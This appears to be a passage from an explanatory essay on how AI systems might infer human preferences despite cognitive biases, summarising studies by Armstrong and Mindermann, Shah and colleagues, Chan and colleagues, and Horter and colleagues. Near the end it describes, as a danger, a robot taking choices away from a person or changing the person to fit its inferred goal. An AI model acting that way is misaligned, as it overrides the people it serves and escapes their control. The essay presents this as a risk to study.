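When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are very simple. Saying that the person wants nothing and acts by fixed habit takes little more than a description of the behaviour. Saying that the person wants the reverse of their real goal, and always fails to get it,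 takes a program about as long as the true explanation does, because it only adds two minus signs.

A sensible explanation also has to specify the size of each error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of their biases would have to explain why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

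Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can fit the observed behaviour, and they give good reasons to think that the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one. Their claim that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture with only informal support.

That conjecture could be false. The shortest description of Ben's behaviour might be one that uses his goals and his errors, just as the shortest description of the planets' movements uses the law of gravity. The explanation that he wants nothing would then be slightly longer than the true one, because it has to include that same description. But the difference might be only a few symbols, and the reversed explanation would be almost as short, so length would be a weak basis for deciding what someone wants.

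People also don't share a definition of error that would settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of a puzzle about gambles, much like one used to test for the certainty effect. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

### Assumptions and evidence that could help

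People judge one another's goals every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. A robot would need similar assumptions. The result doesn't rule out reward inference, but it means designers have to supply more than records of behaviour.

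*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how much information designers would have to supply. On the optimistic view, they would label a few examples of biases and tell the system that people are at least roughly rational. The system could then make sense of psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias, which contain a huge amount of information about human goals and errors.

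On the pessimistic view, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. Paying more for wine because of an irrelevant number is formally very similar to paying more because of its taste. The books wouldn't help a system that couldn't already interpret them, because a psychology paper is itself human behaviour, and the system might learn only to predict what psychologists write. Armstrong doesn't say which view is right. Language models now discuss cognitive biases fluently, which favours the optimistic view. However, naming a well-known bias is easier than deciding whether Ben likes mild soup.

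In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Suppose Ana eats crisps before dinner most evenings but tells the robot not to offer them. If her goals are the same when she eats the crisps and when she gives that instruction, a bias must affect one more than the other. This gives the robot evidence it couldn't get from her actions alone. But it doesn't show whether she eats crisps out of weakness or refuses them to seem disciplined, and Martin accepts that designers would still have to label some biases.

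How a person reaches a decision may also be evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and stays in the game. She may want to win money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and be judging from his confident manner that his hand is even better. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. If Alice were a program, an observer might find her goal by reading the code, provided the names in it were accurate. With a human Alice, researchers would have to find the corresponding parts of her brain.

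### Learning people's biases from data

Designers can't simply program a robot to allow for human errors, because they don't know exactly what form those errors take (Filan, 2020). In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the errors from data.

Researchers give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A system that knows people underestimate how long work takes can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. A system that assumes people overvalue immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and then try to help by creating more late-night writing.

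To escape Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tried two methods, each with a further assumption:

- **Some goals are known.** The network learned to imitate a person's planning from 7,000 tasks in which it was given the reward. The researchers then kept the network fixed and looked for the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour in 1,000 other tasks.
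- **People are nearly rational.** The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner. The researchers then adjusted the network and its guesses about the rewards together, using 8,000 tasks in which all the rewards were unknown.

The experiments tested both methods on simulated people moving around a grid with seven rewards or penalties. Some were too short-sighted to notice distant rewards, and others misjudged the risk of slipping off their path. Some set out for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way. Others foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. Another type planned perfectly, and each type had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions at random.

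The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the most it could earn. The table averages the results over the six consistent types and the six noisy ones.

| Method | Consistent people | Noisy people | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choices | 75% | 85% | 80% |
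| Network that learns biases, some goals known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that learns biases, people assumed nearly rational | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the biases gave the best results overall. But for consistent people it was no better than assuming they had no biases, so most of its advantage came from coping with noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that biases did little harm in these grids because most people eventually reached the best reward, which revealed where it was. Learning the biases helped most clearly with people who were both noisy and prone to temptation. When some goals were known, the network scored about 99 per cent for them, compared with 74 to 77 per cent when it assumed Boltzmann choices.

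The exact calculation did better than every network for consistent people, even though it was wrong about most of their biases. The networks only approximated planning, and the errors this introduced outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2019 that better networks would make the approach more practical.

The second method needed the assumption that people are nearly rational. When the researchers left out the initial training on perfect planning, the method's score fell to about 3 per cent. Without that training, nothing steered the network away from explanations in which people wanted the opposite of what they seemed to want.

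For a household robot, the method with some known goals seems more realistic. If Ana says she wants dinner at seven and serves it at half past, the robot can learn how badly she underestimates cooking times. It could then apply this on an evening when she hasn't said when she wants to eat. This works only if she misjudges time in a similar way on both evenings, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

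### When irrational choices reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a robot can learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, provided it knows in what way the person is irrational.

Suppose Ana likes risotto slightly more than stew. If she is perfectly rational, she chooses it every time, just as she would if she liked it far more. If she instead follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she chooses it 55 per cent of the time when it is worth 0.2 units more to her and 95 per cent when it is worth 3 units more. A robot can then estimate how strongly she prefers risotto from how often she chooses stew instead. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems rational choices reveal nothing about which of the possible rewards a person has, while Boltzmann choices reveal it completely.

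They also simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. They built each by changing one part of the standard calculation for planning ahead. In small random problems, seven of the eight could be more informative than perfect rationality at the right strength. The exception was based on a version of prospect theory, in which people distort gains and losses.

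A simulated driving task shows why. Each driver had one of four goals, which differed in how much speed mattered. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their goal. Those who planned three steps ahead did the same unless they cared enough about speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake.

Chan and colleagues measured the robot's remaining uncertainty by its log loss. Guessing among four equally likely goals gives a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the robot had a loss of 1.38, so it had learned almost nothing. After watching a more dangerous driver who planned only three steps ahead, it had a loss of 0.69, as if it had narrowed the four goals to two.

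These results depend on the robot having the right model of the driver. When it wrongly treated biased people as rational apart from random mistakes, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Suppose Ana eats the leftovers at the front of the fridge because she hasn't noticed the cake behind them. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes leftovers about as much as cake, or more, and will become more confident of this each time she misses the cake.

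An approximate model of the bias often did better than the Boltzmann model. Knowing that people were short-sighted helped the robot, even if it was wrong about how far ahead they planned or exactly how they discounted the future. But Chan and colleagues say that a robot needs a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

These findings seem less favourable to the Boltzmann model than those of Ghosal and colleagues, who found that it could still be useful with biased people. One likely reason is that Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from data, while Chan and colleagues fixed it at 10 in their main comparison, which made the robot confident in its mistakes.

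Chan and colleagues studied only simulated people, each with a single known bias. They had good reason to, because checking an inferred goal requires already knowing the person's true goal. But real people have several biases at once, some still undiscovered. The result shows what a robot could learn from Ana if it had an accurate theory of her errors, which no current robot has.

### Giving less weight to choices that look biased

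Detecting that a choice is probably biased would be easier than modelling the bias exactly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the human judgements that developers use to train language models. Normally, the reward model learns from every judgement with the same β. Horter and colleagues gave each judgement its own β and lowered it when another language model flagged the judgement as possibly biased.

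One example is a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the more detailed answer, although it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If a human judge preferred that answer, the method would give the judgement little weight.

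The language model acting as detector estimates the probability, D, that a judgement reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the probability at which β falls to 0.5, and k controls how sharply it falls. On the larger of their two datasets, the researchers used θ = 0.4 and k = 30. A judgement with a D of 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, while one with a D of 0.5 gets only 0.05, so in practice the method comes close to either keeping a judgement or ignoring it.

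The reward model learns by reducing this loss for every judgement:

−log [1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_chosen − r_rejected)))]

Suppose three people choose the biased answer to a question and one chooses the correct answer. If every judgement has the same β, the loss is lowest when the biased answer scores ln 3 / β higher than the correct one. Changing β changes the size of this gap, but the biased answer always scores higher. If the judgements have different βs, each one shifts the scores, starting from equal, in proportion to its β. The correct answer therefore scores higher if the β of the correct judgement is more than three times that of each biased one. With βs of 0.95 and 0.05, it is 19 times as large.

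Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions designed to bring out cognitive biases. One, called BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, and the other has about 29,000 on 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, then created three judgements favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. The table shows how often the resulting models answered new questions correctly.

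| Training | Larger dataset | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Same β for every judgement, or random βs | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
| β lowered for judgements that look biased | 67.6% | 49.2% |

With a fixed β, the model learned to give the biased answer almost every time, even though a quarter of the judgements favoured the correct one. Training amplified the majority's choice, as it did with the neighbours' preference for flattery. Fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1 all failed, as expected from the calculation above.

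On the larger dataset, varying β improved the model's result by 25 percentage points over the untrained model, without significantly changing its score on a separate test of truthfulness. On BRU, the model scored 49.2 per cent, about what it would get by guessing between the two possible answers. The method kept it from learning the bias but didn't teach it to answer correctly. BRU had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

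The method still worked on the larger dataset when the researchers changed the share of biased judgements.

| Biased judgements for each correct one | Fixed β | Variable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The detector also needed to assess the chosen answer, not just the question. In a test on BRU, lowering β for every judgement on a question likely to cause bias left the model's accuracy at 9.4 per cent. Lowering it only when the chosen answer looked biased raised accuracy to 54.6 per cent. An unbiased answer to such a question is especially useful for training the reward model, and lowering β for every judgement on the question discards that information.

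### How far the variable-β result goes

The judges in this experiment were simulated. Horter and colleagues decided which answers were biased and how often the judges would choose them. Real judges would be wrong more often on some questions than on others, and many of their disagreements would be about taste. The experiment shows that the method can recover correct answers from judgements with a known kind of error, but not how well it would work on ordinary human feedback.

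Most of the information about which answers were correct came from the detector. On BRU, the detector was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which gave the biased answer a higher D than the correct one in 98 per cent of pairs. On the larger dataset, it was a small Mistral model, which did so in 82 per cent. Choosing the answer with the lower D would have been more accurate than using the trained models, which scored 49 per cent on BRU and 68 per cent on the larger dataset. Horter and colleagues' comparisons didn't include a model trained directly on the detector's output. Human judgements would still be needed for questions of taste, where the detector has no information about what people want.

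The detector may also share people's biases, since language models show many of them. On the larger dataset, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the detector recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by no more than 1 point for the four it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time. When the researchers added random errors to the detector's estimates, the method still did more good than harm. They didn't test the effect of a bias that the detector shares with people, which would produce errors in the same direction every time. The detector would then give the biased judgements full weight and discount the correct ones.

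For the larger dataset, the researchers partly guarded against this by checking the detector on 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversing its estimates where it was consistently wrong. These labels are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the people who wrote them had already decided which answers were errors. Such labels are easy to justify for the Linda puzzle, which has a provably correct answer, but nobody could write them for Ben's soup without knowing how salty he likes it.

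Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's choices risks paternalism, but say they do so only in situations where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a more serious danger if a robot acts on its own view of what someone really wants. Whenever that person's choices fall short of the inferred goal, the robot can score higher by taking the choice away from them. It may also do so by changing the person so that they pursue something easier to achieve.

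When the robot can talk to Ana, it can check with her whether she has made a mistake. Suppose she refuses Ben's coin toss, which he is willing to repeat 100 times. The robot could explain that she would almost certainly come out ahead and ask her again. If she accepts, she probably refused at first because the odds were hard to work out. If she still refuses, the robot has better reason to treat her caution as a preference. The robot still assumes that her informed choice is a better guide to what she wants than her first one, but Ana can tell it if she disagrees.
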